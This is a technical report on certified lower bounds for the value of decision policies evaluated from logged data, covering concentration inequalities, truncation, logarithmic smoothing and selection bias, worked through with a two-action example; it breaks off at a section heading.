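# High-confidence lower bounds on the value of decision policies learned from logged data

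## What does a guarantee on a learned policy's value promise?

A high-confidence lower bound on the value of a decision policy is a number, computed from records of past decisions, that the policy's true average reward exceeds with a stated probability, usually 95%. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Companies and public bodies keep large logs of their current policy's decisions and the outcomes, such as which advertisement a website showed and whether the visitor clicked, or which patients got a treatment and how they fared. An analyst can develop a new policy from such a log without trying it on anybody. Before deploying it, the people responsible want some assurance that it is good enough, and usually that it beats the current policy.

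The problem takes its name from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Thomas and colleagues objected that earlier methods estimated a new policy's performance without indicating how far to trust the estimate. They studied advertising, and listed news recommendation, medical diagnosis and automatic dosing of an anaesthetic among the applications held back by safety concerns. Economists reached the same question by studying treatment rules, which are policies that decide, for example, who gets a place in a job-training programme. A newer application is choosing which language model should answer a request, an example used in both *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) and *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault,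 2026).

### The setting and the weighting identity

Each record has three parts. The context X is whatever the system noted before deciding, the action A is what it then did, and the reward R is a number between 0 and 1, higher being better. Contexts arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Given a context x, the logging policy π0 (also called the behaviour policy) picks action a with probability π0(a | x), and a reward follows whose average is r(x, a). There are n records. The value of a new policy π is the average reward it would earn if someone deployed it:

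V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) r(X, a) ]

This notation is close to that of Aouali (2026), *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis whose main examples are recommender systems and online advertising.

The log contains rewards only for actions that the logging policy happened to take, in the proportions in which it took them. The remedy is to reweight. The importance weight of a record is the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the logging policy, w(x, a) = π(a | x) / π0(a | x). With actions drawn from π0, the average of weight times reward is

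E[ w(X, A) R ] = E[ Σₐ π0(a | X) · (π(a | X) / π0(a | X)) · r(X, a) ] = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) r(X, a) ] = V(π)

The logging probability cancels, and the new policy's value is what remains. Put the average over the n records in place of the expectation and the result is the inverse propensity estimate ("propensity" being an older word for the logging probability):

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) Rᵢ

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average V(π) over many repetitions of the logging. All of this assumes that the same kinds of context appear after deployment and that each action still leads to the same rewards. Kitagawa, Lopez and Rowley (2022), in *Stochastic treatment choice with empirical welfare updating*, list this as a separate assumption, called external validity.

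### A log of 10,000 decisions

The rest of this report uses a small example with two actions, A and B, no contexts, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The new policy always chooses B.

| Action | Logging probability | Records | Rewarded | Weight under "always B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1,000 | 600 | 10 |

The logging policy collected 5,100 rewards in 10,000 decisions, an average of 0.51 per decision. "Always B" takes B with probability 1, while the logging policy took it with probability 0.1, so each B record gets a weight of 10. The A records get a weight of 0. The B records contain 600 rewards, so the estimated value of "Always B" is 10 × 600 / 10,000 = 0.60 per decision.

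This estimate uses only 1,000 of the log's 10,000 entries, and each success among them adds 0.001 to it. The estimate also depends on how often the logging policy happened to choose B. If it had randomly chosen B 1,050 times with the same success rate, giving 630 successes, the estimate would have been 0.63, because the divisor stays at 10,000.

The question is whether anyone can certify that the value of "always B" is above 0.51. Treating 0.51 as a known target is a simplification, since it is also an average over a finite sample. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by averaging (w − 1)R, whose expectation is the difference between the two policies' values, V(π) − V(π0). In the example that average is (9 × 600 − 4,500) / 10,000 = 0.09, which equals 0.60 − 0.51. A fixed target keeps the arithmetic short, and it is realistic when the policy that sets it has run long enough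 to leave little doubt about its average.

### Three assumptions about the data

The first assumption, absolute continuity, is that in each context the logging policy gave a non-zero probability to every action the new policy may take there. Positivity, or strict overlap, is the stronger condition that the logging probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. Unconfoundedness means that, given the recorded context, the logged action did not depend on anything else that affects the reward.

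Absolute continuity makes the cancellation in the identity valid. Without it, the new policy could take actions that the logging policy never took, and those actions would contribute nothing to the sum on the left, however much the new policy would earn from them. The identity does not require positivity, but positivity caps the weights. If no logging probability is below 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a single lucky record can inflate the estimate. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) makes the same distinction for studies of a treatment's average effect, where the weaker condition is enough to determine the effect in principle but not to estimate it efficiently.

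Each case has two potential outcomes, the reward it would yield under A and the reward it would yield under B, and the log shows only one of them. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same recorded context, this pair of rewards is independent of the action taken. A logging policy that draws its actions at random satisfies this assumption by construction. The assumption fails if a nurse gives treatment B to the patients who look stronger and doesn't record how they look. The 600 successes would then partly reflect which patients got B.

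In the example the logging policy chose B by a random draw with probability 0.1, so all three assumptions hold.

### The certificate

A certificate is a number L, computed from the log, such that

P( V(π) ≥ L ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the error probability, 0.05 for a 95% bound. The probability here is over the drawing of the data. V(π) is a fixed number that nobody knows, while L would come out differently with a different log. An analyst who repeated the whole procedure on fresh logs would report too high an L at most one time in twenty. This has to be true for every distribution of rewards that the assumptions permit, because no one can tell which of them is the real one.

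Andrews and Chen, who work with losses and so with upper bounds, give what seems the right reading of the guarantee for a single log. A favourable certificate means that either the recommended decision is good or something improbable has happened. The analyst cannot tell from the inequality which is the case.

When the policy was learned from the log, both π and L vary with the data, and the inequality has to hold for whichever policy is learned. This is much harder to guarantee than the same inequality for a policy fixed in advance.

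With rewards between 0 and 1, L = 0 is a valid certificate for any policy. The hard part is making L high enough to be useful, so Bourigault and Bourigault judge a procedure by how rarely it certifies a bad policy and how reliably it certifies a good one. They add that an inconclusive result does not show that the policy is unsafe. For example, if L for "always B" were 0.48, B might still be worth 0.60.

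The natural rule is to deploy the new policy only if L exceeds the target. A policy no better than the logging one is then deployed with probability at most δ, which is the requirement Wang starts from. Andrews and Chen work out what this guarantees in expectation. With δ = 0.05, someone who keeps a default worth 0.51 unless L exceeds 0.51 can expect at least 0.95 × 0.51 ≈ 0.48, even if the policies deployed by mistake are worth nothing.

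### An average, not a promise to each person

V(π) is an average over cases. Even if "always B" is worth exactly 0.60, four cases in ten fail under it.

Forecasting the next case is a separate problem with its own methods. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) explicitly distinguishes such forecasts from the usual confidence interval for an expected value. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) build intervals for an individual reward with two error probabilities, one for the chance that the log was misleading and one for the share of future cases that fall outside the interval. For "always B", a set that covers the next reward 95% of the time has to contain both 0 and 1, however large the log, while the lower bound on the average can rise towards B's true value as the log grows. Bourigault and Bourigault study a problem with the same two kinds of probability,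 in which an operator wants at least 99% of requests to stay within a cost budget. The 99% requirement limits the share of bad cases, and the confidence level limits the chance of certifying wrongly that the requirement is met.

A policy with a better average outcome can also leave some people worse off. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, bounds how many people are harmed by a change from one treatment to another when the outcome is success or failure. Suppose the true success rates are 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. Switching from A to B harms nobody if half the population succeeds with either treatment, a tenth succeeds only with B and the rest succeed with neither. But the same rates also arise if 40% succeed only with A, 50% only with B and 10% with either, and then the switch harms 40% of people. Kallus's bounds give exactly this range, from 0 to 40%, and a larger experiment would not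 narrow it because nobody receives both treatments. Recorded characteristics that predict outcomes can narrow it somewhat. A certificate that B's success rate exceeds 0.51 could therefore hold even if the switch harmed many people, and limiting that harm requires a different guarantee.

### Value against regret

Much of the theory of policy learning bounds regret, the shortfall V(π\*) − V(π) between the learned policy π and π\*, the best policy in the class. A good regret bound does not imply a good certificate, or vice versa. Suppose the best policy in some class is worth 0.45 and the logging policy is worth 0.51. A method that finds the best policy in the class has zero regret, but that policy is still worse than the logging policy. For a policy learned from a different class, a certificate of 0.55 would show that it beats the logging policy, but another policy in that class might be worth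 0.80.

In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove both a lower bound on value and a regret bound for one selection rule. The lower bound, which they call a "reporting guarantee", is a welfare level reported with the recommended policy, which the policy reaches with the stated confidence. When the penalty for imprecision is large enough, the regret bound depends on how precisely the data measure the value of the best candidate policy, which is unknown. In reinforcement learning, "policy certificate" can mean an upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy, as in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). From here on, "certificate" always means a lower bound on value.

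### The estimate and the bound

The inverse propensity estimate is correct on average over repeated logs, but an estimate from a single log may be too high, and its value doesn't show by how much. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for moving from point estimates to bounds on a policy's worst-case performance.

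A policy's lower bound can be far below its estimated value. For the rule of treating everyone, *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) reports an estimated gain of $1,289.66 per head and a 95% lower bound of $717.52. If the programme cost $1,000 a head, it would look worthwhile based on the estimate but not on the lower bound. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) used 100,000 recorded sequences of decisions in a digital marketing test and estimated a click rate of 0.00484 for a new policy, against 0.00432 for the old one. The lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447, which was still above the old rate.

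More data raises the bound. Thomas and colleagues ran an advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. In the simulator, the old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. Two million simulated visitors gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy. That certified an improvement, though they thought it might be too small to justify the cost of switching. With three million more visitors, the bound rose to 0.0803.

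The estimate for "always B" is 0.09 above the target of 0.51. Each rewarded B record adds 0.001 to the estimate, so with 510 successes instead of 600 it would have equalled the target exactly. To judge whether the extra 90 could plausibly be due to luck, we need a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of random quantities is likely to stray from its expectation.

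## How is a lower bound derived for one policy fixed in advance?

Suppose the analyst chose "always B" before looking at the log. Let X be a record's weight times its reward. The X's are independent and non-negative, and each has expectation V(π). In the example, 600 of them equal 10 and the other 9,400 equal 0, so their average X̄ is 0.60. Each bound below takes an average of this kind and subtracts an allowance for sampling error, but the bounds differ in what determines the size of that allowance.

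The most familiar method is the normal approximation, which subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and gives 0.561 here. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists it as one of four ways to build an interval for a new policy's value. The others are the bootstrap (recomputing the estimate on resampled copies of the log), empirical likelihood (finding the lowest value that a plausible reweighting of the records supports) and concentration inequalities. Only concentration inequalities hold at every sample size, while the other three become accurate as the log grows. The difference can matter even with a fairly large log. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) tested a lower bound from empirical likelihood on simulated logs of 10,000 records. The bound was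 very close to the true value on average, but for small δ it exceeded the true value more often than δ allows. So 0.561 is a useful indication of what a good bound might reach, but it isn't guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Let b be the largest value that X could possibly take, which is 10 in the example. Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ

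V ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.0122. The allowance is ten times that, or 0.122, so the lower bound is 0.60 − 0.122 = 0.478. This is below the target of 0.51, so this evidence does not justify deploying "always B".

The formula uses only the data's average and possible range, so the bound must hold even for the distribution with the largest variance on that range. That distribution puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10, which gives a variance of b²/4 = 25. The actual variance of the X's is 5.64.

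Large weights make this mismatch much worse. Since X never exceeds b, the average of X² is at most b times the average of X, so the variance can grow only in proportion to b. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance that grows with b². With 10,000 records, the allowance exceeds 1, the most any policy can be worth, whenever a weight above 82 is possible, even if no such weight appears in the log.

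### Using the variance

Bernstein's inequality replaces the worst-case variance with the true one. The true variance is unknown, so the version that people use, due to Maurer and Pontil, puts in the sample variance s² and pays a little extra for it:

V ≥ X̄ − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 b ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

This is the empirical Bernstein bound. It uses 2/δ instead of 1/δ because either the average or the variance estimate can now be too far off, and the two share the error probability. In the example, the variance term is 0.0645 and the range term is 0.0086. With the same data and confidence level as before, the lower bound for B is now 0.527, which is above 0.51.

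*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that, in general, Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest possible weight, while Bernstein-type bounds depend on the weights' second moment, the average of their squares. The empirical Bernstein bound still has b in its last term, but divided by n instead of √n, so it hardly matters when the weights are moderate. *SNPL* (2025), a method for improving a policy on several objectives at once, still uses this bound to build its finite-sample lower bounds.

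The range term can still make the empirical Bernstein bound useless when weights can be extremely large. Suppose that in one context in 1,000 the logging policy in the example had chosen B with a probability of only 0.001. That choice would occur in that context about once in a million decisions, so a log of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no record of it and would look just like the original log. But the largest possible weight would now be 1,000. Hoeffding's allowance would rise to 12.2 and the range term would rise from 0.0086 to 0.86, so both bounds would fall below zero even if no record in the log had that weight.

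### Cutting off the upper tail

The remedy that Thomas and colleagues proposed is to cap the X's. Choose a threshold c and replace each X by Y = min(X, c). The Y's lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them with c in place of b:

V ≥ Ȳ − √( 2 s²_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

Strictly, this is a lower bound on the expectation of Y. But cutting off the upper tail ensures Y is never larger than X, so the expectation of Y is at most V and the bound also holds for V. The same argument doesn't work for an upper bound, because an upper bound on the expectation of Y could lie below V.

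In the altered example, truncating at c = 10 restores the bound of 0.527. Truncation cannot help in the original example, because all the non-zero X's equal 10. A lower threshold would shrink the bound in proportion, so c = 5 would give 0.263. In general, lowering the threshold reduces the looseness that comes from a wide range, but it also discards part of the policy's value.

The proof requires a threshold c that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a twentieth of the records to predict which c would give the highest bound, then computed the bound from the remaining records.

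They tested the idea on a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Each record was a trajectory of up to 20 decisions, and its weight was the product of the probability ratios at every step. Such products can explode. The largest possible X was over a billion, though the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the true value did too. The 95% lower bounds were:

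| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncation, then empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

With 100,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the range by about 0.004, and the last term of empirical Bernstein multiplies it by about 0.00009. Both products are still very large when the range is over a billion. The best threshold was around 100, less than a third of the largest value observed.

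Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample instead of b. The bound is effectively the average over all records after the largest X's, up to a fraction √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the records, are set to zero. For 100,000 trajectories the fraction is 0.43%. Zeroing those values lowered the estimate from 0.191 to 0.055, so fewer than one trajectory in 200 had supplied about 70% of it. In the example the fraction is 1.36%, each zeroed X equals 10, and the bound is 0.464, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

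### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Part of the luck in the inverse propensity estimate comes from how often the logging policy happened to draw B. The self-normalised estimate removes it by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

For the recorded log, the self-normalised estimate is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60. With the 1,050 B records and 630 successes imagined earlier, it would be 6,300 / 10,500, which is still 0.60 rather than 0.63. The estimate also always lies between 0 and 1.

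There are two costs. The estimate is no longer unbiased, and the shared denominator ties the records together, so inequalities for averages of independent quantities do not apply. Kuzborskij and colleagues turned to the Efron–Stein approach, which works for any function of independent inputs. It asks how much the result would move if one input were drawn afresh, squares that change, and adds up the squares over all inputs. Redrawing an action requires only the logging policy, so a computer can simulate the necessary terms without knowing how contexts or rewards are distributed. With x = ln(2/δ), the resulting bound is

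V ≥ B · ( V̂_SN − ε ) − √( x / (2n) )

where negative brackets count as zero. The term ε comes from the redrawing calculation. B is a factor of at most 1 that corrects for bias and shrinks as the two policies diverge, and the last term covers luck in which contexts arrived.

The published proof had a mistake in the bias factor. The proof relied on Harris' inequality, which says that a function increasing in independent inputs and a function decreasing in them cannot be positively correlated. Kuzborskij and colleagues had treated the numerator, Σ wR, as increasing in the weights. But a record's weight and reward both depend on its action, so a larger weight can come with a smaller reward. It is still not known whether the original step is true.

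Their corrected proof also assumes that rewards are "one-hot", meaning that in each context exactly one action has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. This assumption fits classification, where one label is right, but not most medical or advertising logs. It also rules out the running example, in which A succeeds half the time and B six times in ten. (Putting the example's numbers into the formula anyway gives only about 0.40.) The correction also makes the bias factor smaller. On a synthetic problem with 5,000 records, the factor fell from about 0.99 to 0.96, which is minor, as they say. The drop was more serious on the smallest real data set, with 1,484 records, where the factor fell from 0.82 to 0.56 for one of the policies.

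### Adding a constant to the logging probability

A simpler way to tame the weights is to add a small constant γ to the logging probability in the denominator:

Ṽ = (1/n) Σᵢ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) Rᵢ / ( π0(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) + γ )

(Here Xᵢ is the context, as in the first section.) No term can exceed 1/γ. The method is called implicit exploration, because it has a similar effect to mixing some uniformly random exploration into the logging policy. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, brought it over from online learning. For a single fixed policy their bound is

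V ≥ Ṽ − ln(1/δ) / (2γn)

It has no range or variance term and needs no minimum logging probability. With γ = 0.005, the weight of a B record falls from 10 to 9.52, and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.571. The allowance is 0.030, so the bound is 0.571 − 0.030 = 0.541.

The bound can be this simple because a lower bound on V fails only when the estimate is too high, and shrinking the weights guards against that error. Because no reward is negative, no single record can pull the estimate far below V, though a single heavily weighted success can push it far above. Gabbianelli and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier results to symmetric inequalities, which give looser bounds because they guard against errors in both directions. They advise against using two-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates at all when rewards are positive.

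### Logarithmic smoothing

The tightest of these bounds on the running example is also the easiest to prove in full. Sakhi and colleagues, who call the method logarithmic smoothing, state the bound for costs, so the signs are reversed here. X again stands for weight times reward, and λ > 0 is a fixed number.

The expectation of X is at most V. (It equals V under absolute continuity, and a later section takes up the case where it falls short.) Therefore

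E[ 1 + λX ] ≤ 1 + λV

Divide each record's 1 + λXᵢ by 1 + λV and multiply the results together:

M = Πᵢ (1 + λXᵢ) / (1 + λV)

The records are independent, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Each of these expectations is at most 1, so E[M] ≤ 1. M is also never negative, because no X is negative.

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with an expectation of at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If it reached 20 more often than one time in twenty, those occasions alone would push its average above 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, M is below 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives

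Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − n ln(1 + λV) ≤ ln(1/δ)

Everything in this line is known except V. Solving for it gives the bound:

V ≥ (1/λ) [ exp( (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ]

With λ = 0.01 in the example, the 600 rewarded B records each contribute ln(1.1) = 0.0953, and the others contribute ln(1) = 0. The average over all 10,000 records is 0.00572. Subtracting ln(20)/10,000 = 0.00030 leaves 0.00542, so the bound is 100 × (e^0.00542 − 1) = 0.543.

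The proof assumes only that the values are independent and nonnegative. It doesn't use the largest possible weight, so the altered example with its unseen weight of 1,000 gives the same 0.543. If a record with that weight appeared and had a reward, the logarithm would shrink its contribution. An X of 10 counts as ln(1.1)/0.01 = 9.5 in the smoothed average, and an X of 1,000 counts as 240. The method is therefore a gentle form of truncation, with 1/λ acting as the threshold.

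The requirement that no X be negative excludes doubly robust estimates, which combine reweighting with a model's predictions of the rewards and can have negative terms. Sakhi and colleagues left the extension to these estimates open.

For small λ, and X's that vary as widely as they do here, the bound is roughly

X̄ − (λ/2) × (average of X²) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

In the example, the lower bound is 0.60 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.54. The first penalty is for smoothing and grows with λ, while the second is for confidence and shrinks as λ grows. The empirical Bernstein bound makes the same trade-off implicitly, but it has further penalties for estimating the variance and for the range.

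Sakhi and colleagues derived the bound less directly, from a family of bounds built on the averages of X², X³ and so on. For each bound, they looked for the best way to shrink the X's. For the second-moment bound, which stops at X², the best choice is to clip every X at 1/λ. Most earlier work clipped only the weight, which is equivalent only if every reward is 0 or 1. The second-moment bound gives 0.542 in the example, and they argue that with a well-chosen λ it beats empirical Bernstein whenever the weights are substantial. If the bound includes all the powers, the best choice is to leave the X's unchanged, and the infinite sum becomes the logarithm.

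They also proved that logarithmic smoothing never gives a looser bound than implicit exploration when γ = λ/2. For any z ≥ 0, ln(1 + z) is at least z / (1 + z/2). With z = λX, this implies that a record's smoothed value is at least as large as its implicit-exploration value, π R / (π0 + λ/2), because neither π nor R exceeds 1. The final exponential step can only raise the bound further. In the example, the difference is only 0.002.

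All the bounds that are valid for "always B", at δ = 0.05:

| Method | Lower bound | Clears 0.51? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 0.464 | No |
| Hoeffding | 0.478 | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.527 | Yes |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.005 | 0.541 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.543 | Yes |

Nothing about B, the log or the confidence level changes from row to row. The choice of inequality alone decides whether B gets deployed.

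### Fixing λ before seeing the data

The derivation applied Markov's inequality to one product, with one value of λ. An analyst who tries many values on the log and reports the highest bound needs all the corresponding products to stay below 1/δ, and the probability that at least one does not can be larger than δ. For the same reason, reporting the highest of the five bounds in the table is not a valid 95% procedure unless the analyst divides the error probability among them.

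So λ has to come from somewhere other than the rewards in the log, and a bad choice is expensive. In the example λ = 0.001 gives 0.297 and λ = 0.1 gives 0.422. Balancing the two penalties above leads to an ideal value of about

λ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / ( n × E[X²] ) )

which requires the second moment of X, and nobody knows that in advance. Sakhi and colleagues used 1/√n in their evaluation experiments. For 10,000 records this is 0.01, and since the average of X² in the example is 6, the formula gives 0.01 as well. That is luck. If the logging policy had chosen B only one time in 100, the second moment would be about 60 and the ideal λ about 0.003.

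Some better-informed choices of λ keep the guarantee. In the example, the two policies alone determine the second moment of the weights. A weight of 10 occurs with probability 0.1, so the second moment is 0.1 × 10² = 10. Rewards are at most 1, so E[X²] can't be larger. Using 10 in the formula gives λ = 0.0077 without looking at any rewards, and the resulting bound is 0.540. Another option is to set aside part of the log for choosing λ, as Thomas and colleagues did for their threshold.

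### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

A third option is to average over all the choices. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, do this with a gambling argument. To test whether the policy's value could be as low as some number ν, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar. Before each record the gambler stakes a fraction β of the current wealth on an asset that multiplies the stake by X/ν, and keeps the rest in cash. Each record multiplies the wealth by

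1 − β + βX/ν

If the true value is ν, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the wealth then reaches 1/δ dollars with probability at most δ. We rule out any ν at which the log would have given the gambler more than 1/δ dollars, and the lowest remaining ν is the lower bound.

Logarithmic smoothing is a special case. If the gambler stakes β = λν / (1 + λν), each record multiplies the wealth by (1 + λX) / (1 + λν), which is the factor in the proof above with ν in place of V. Because β depends only on λ and ν, fixing λ in advance also fixes the gambler's bets for each ν.

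Ryu and colleagues instead divide the opening dollar among gamblers with every possible β from 0 to 1, using a scheme that Cover devised for investment portfolios. A mixture of fair games is still fair, so the proof still holds, and we no longer have to choose λ. The best single β would have earned at most √(π(n + 1)) times the combined wealth, where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. This factor is 177 for 10,000 records, but it has little effect on the bound because only its logarithm enters.

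In the running example, the mixture gives a lower bound of 0.516. This is still above the target, but it is lower than the empirical Bernstein bound and much lower than the bound from logarithmic smoothing, whose λ happens to suit this example. The mixture helps when the default λ is a poor choice. Suppose the new policy is identical to the logging policy and all 10,000 logged decisions succeeded, so every X equals 1. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.01 then gives only 0.970, while even Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.988 and the mixture gives more than 0.999.

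Logarithmic smoothing falls 0.03 short on that log because λ is far too small. When all the X's are equal, the exponential in the formula exactly undoes the logarithm, so smoothing doesn't lower the bound. The whole shortfall comes from the confidence penalty, ln(1/δ)/(λn), and with λ = 1 the bound would have been 0.999. The mixture includes gamblers who bet that boldly, so it doesn't depend on guessing a good value in advance.

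Ryu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies selected by their bound. It depends on the standard deviation of the X's, whereas earlier guarantees depended on the second moment. The improvement is small for policies far from the logging policy (in the example, the variance is 5.64 and the second moment is 6), but it can be large for a successful policy that resembles the logging policy.

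Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, identify a related weakness in Sakhi and colleagues' learning guarantee. Its variance-like term does not vanish even when the logging policy is already the best one, which keeps the learned policy's shortfall from shrinking faster than 1/√n. They attribute this to the quantity being estimated, not to a loose proof. They change both that quantity and the estimator, which gives faster convergence under mild conditions. They also extend the original bound to logs that arrive in batches, where the product M has to be monitored over time, as a later section explains.

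These techniques give only lower bounds. Ryu and colleagues note that an upper bound is harder to obtain for non-negative quantities without a known maximum. Even if no enormous value of X appears in the log, such values may exist and raise the true average. Checking whether a policy is good enough requires only a lower bound.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* extends the approach beyond the average reward. It bounds the error in the estimated distribution of rewards under a new policy, which gives the probability that a reward falls below each possible level. This is useful when bad outcomes matter as well as the mean. The bound builds on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which also underlies Anderson's bound. Earlier versions for reweighted data scaled with the largest possible weight. For a policy fixed in advance, the new bound replaces that weight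 with a typically smaller constant computed from the data.

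## Why does the guarantee fail for a selected policy, and how can a finite list be certified?

The bounds for "always B" each fail at most 5% of the time, provided the analyst chose the policy before looking at the log. Suppose instead that an analyst scores 1,000 rules on the same 10,000 records and reports the bound for the one with the highest estimate, when every rule has the same true value as the logging policy, 0.51. If the estimates are about as precise as the one for "always B", each has a standard error of 0.022. If their errors are also independent, the highest estimate will on average be 3.24 standard errors too high, at about 0.58. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.01 then gives that rule a lower bound of about 0.525, which is above its true value.

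The bound holds for any single rule. A rule worth 0.51 gets a certificate above 0.51 only if at least 566 of its records are rewarded, and the expected number is 510. This happens with a probability of about 0.6%, well below the permitted 5%. But among 1,000 such rules, about six will reach 566 by chance, and an analyst who picks the rule with the highest estimate will pick one of them. The chance that the selected rule's certificate is false is therefore over 99%.

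Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, simulated policies that had no effect. The top estimates were biased upwards, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less often as the number of policies grew. They also re-analysed data on charitable giving, in which the second-best approach was to ask donors for 25% more than their highest past gift. After correction, there was no longer sufficient evidence that this approach worked, but its estimated effect had fallen only slightly, so they cautioned against reading much into the change.

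A larger log reduces the error in the false certificates but hardly changes how often they occur. With a million records, the best of the 1,000 rules would score about 0.517 and get a bound of just under 0.512, still above the true 0.51. The rules all have the same true value, so whichever one scores highest in a given log does so by luck. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, studies the same problem in sequential decisions, where the usual intervals for a fixed policy can fail if several policies are optimal. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins in nearly every log and the selection does little harm, but the analyst doesn't know beforehand whether this is the case.

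### Which lists count as fixed

The remedies for a finite list assume that the log did not influence which policies are on it. A list fixed before anyone saw the log qualifies. So does a list built from other data, such as ten policies trained on last year's log and scored on this year's. Chernozhukov and colleagues also allow candidates constructed on an independent sample.

A list of policies fitted to the same log doesn't qualify, however short it is. Suppose each record in the example carried a different visitor number, and a rule repeats the logged action for every visitor who succeeded and takes the other action for every visitor who failed. Only the rewarded records match this rule. The 4,500 A records each have a weight of 1/0.9 and the 600 B records each have a weight of 10, so the estimate is (5,000 + 6,000) / 10,000 = 1.10. The single-policy bound from logarithmic smoothing is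 1.045, although no policy can be worth more than 1. This list contains only one rule, but a different log would have produced a different one, so a correction has to cover every rule the fitting procedure could have returned. For 10,000 visitors and two actions there are 2^10,000 such rules, far too many for the corrections below to leave a useful bound. Families this large, or infinite, need the PAC-Bayes bounds of the next section.

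Extending the list after seeing the scores causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an analyst scores ten candidates, notices that two did well, and adds an eleventh that combines them. Correcting for eleven candidates isn't enough, because the eleventh would have been different if another pair had done well. If the analyst had decided beforehand to allow a combination of any two, there would have been 45 possible combinations and 55 candidates in all. Dropping the poor performers after scoring them doesn't reduce the number of candidates to correct for.

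### Certifying on fresh records

The simplest remedy is to split the log in half. The analyst can use one half in any way, including fitting and discarding policies, to choose a single policy. The other half played no part in the choice, so the chosen policy counts as fixed in advance for those records. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this is standard practice in machine learning, where a model is trained on one data set and tested on another.

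Splitting the log adds no penalty per candidate, but it halves the number of records used for the certificate. If "always B" is the nominee and its estimated value on the 5,000 held-out records is again 0.60, logarithmic smoothing with λ = 1/√5,000 ≈ 0.014 gives a lower bound of 0.521, compared with 0.543 on the full log, which is still above 0.51.

Splitting the log also makes the best policy less likely to be nominated. Suppose that "always B" is truly worth 0.60 and the other 999 candidate rules are each worth 0.51. On the full log, the highest estimate among the 999 will be about 0.58, and "always B" will score above it roughly three times in four. On half the log, standard errors are larger by a factor of √2, so the highest estimate among the 999 will be about 0.61, and "always B" will score above it fewer than two times in five. If one of the 999 is nominated instead, its lower bound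 on the second half will be around 0.44. That low bound keeps the analyst from overrating the rule, but the analyst has still missed the one policy worth deploying.

An analyst can hedge by nominating several policies and correcting for their number, but with five nominees the bound for "always B" falls to 0.498 at the same λ. Making the second part of the log larger than the first raises the certified lower bound but makes the choice of policy less reliable.

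### Sharing out the error probability

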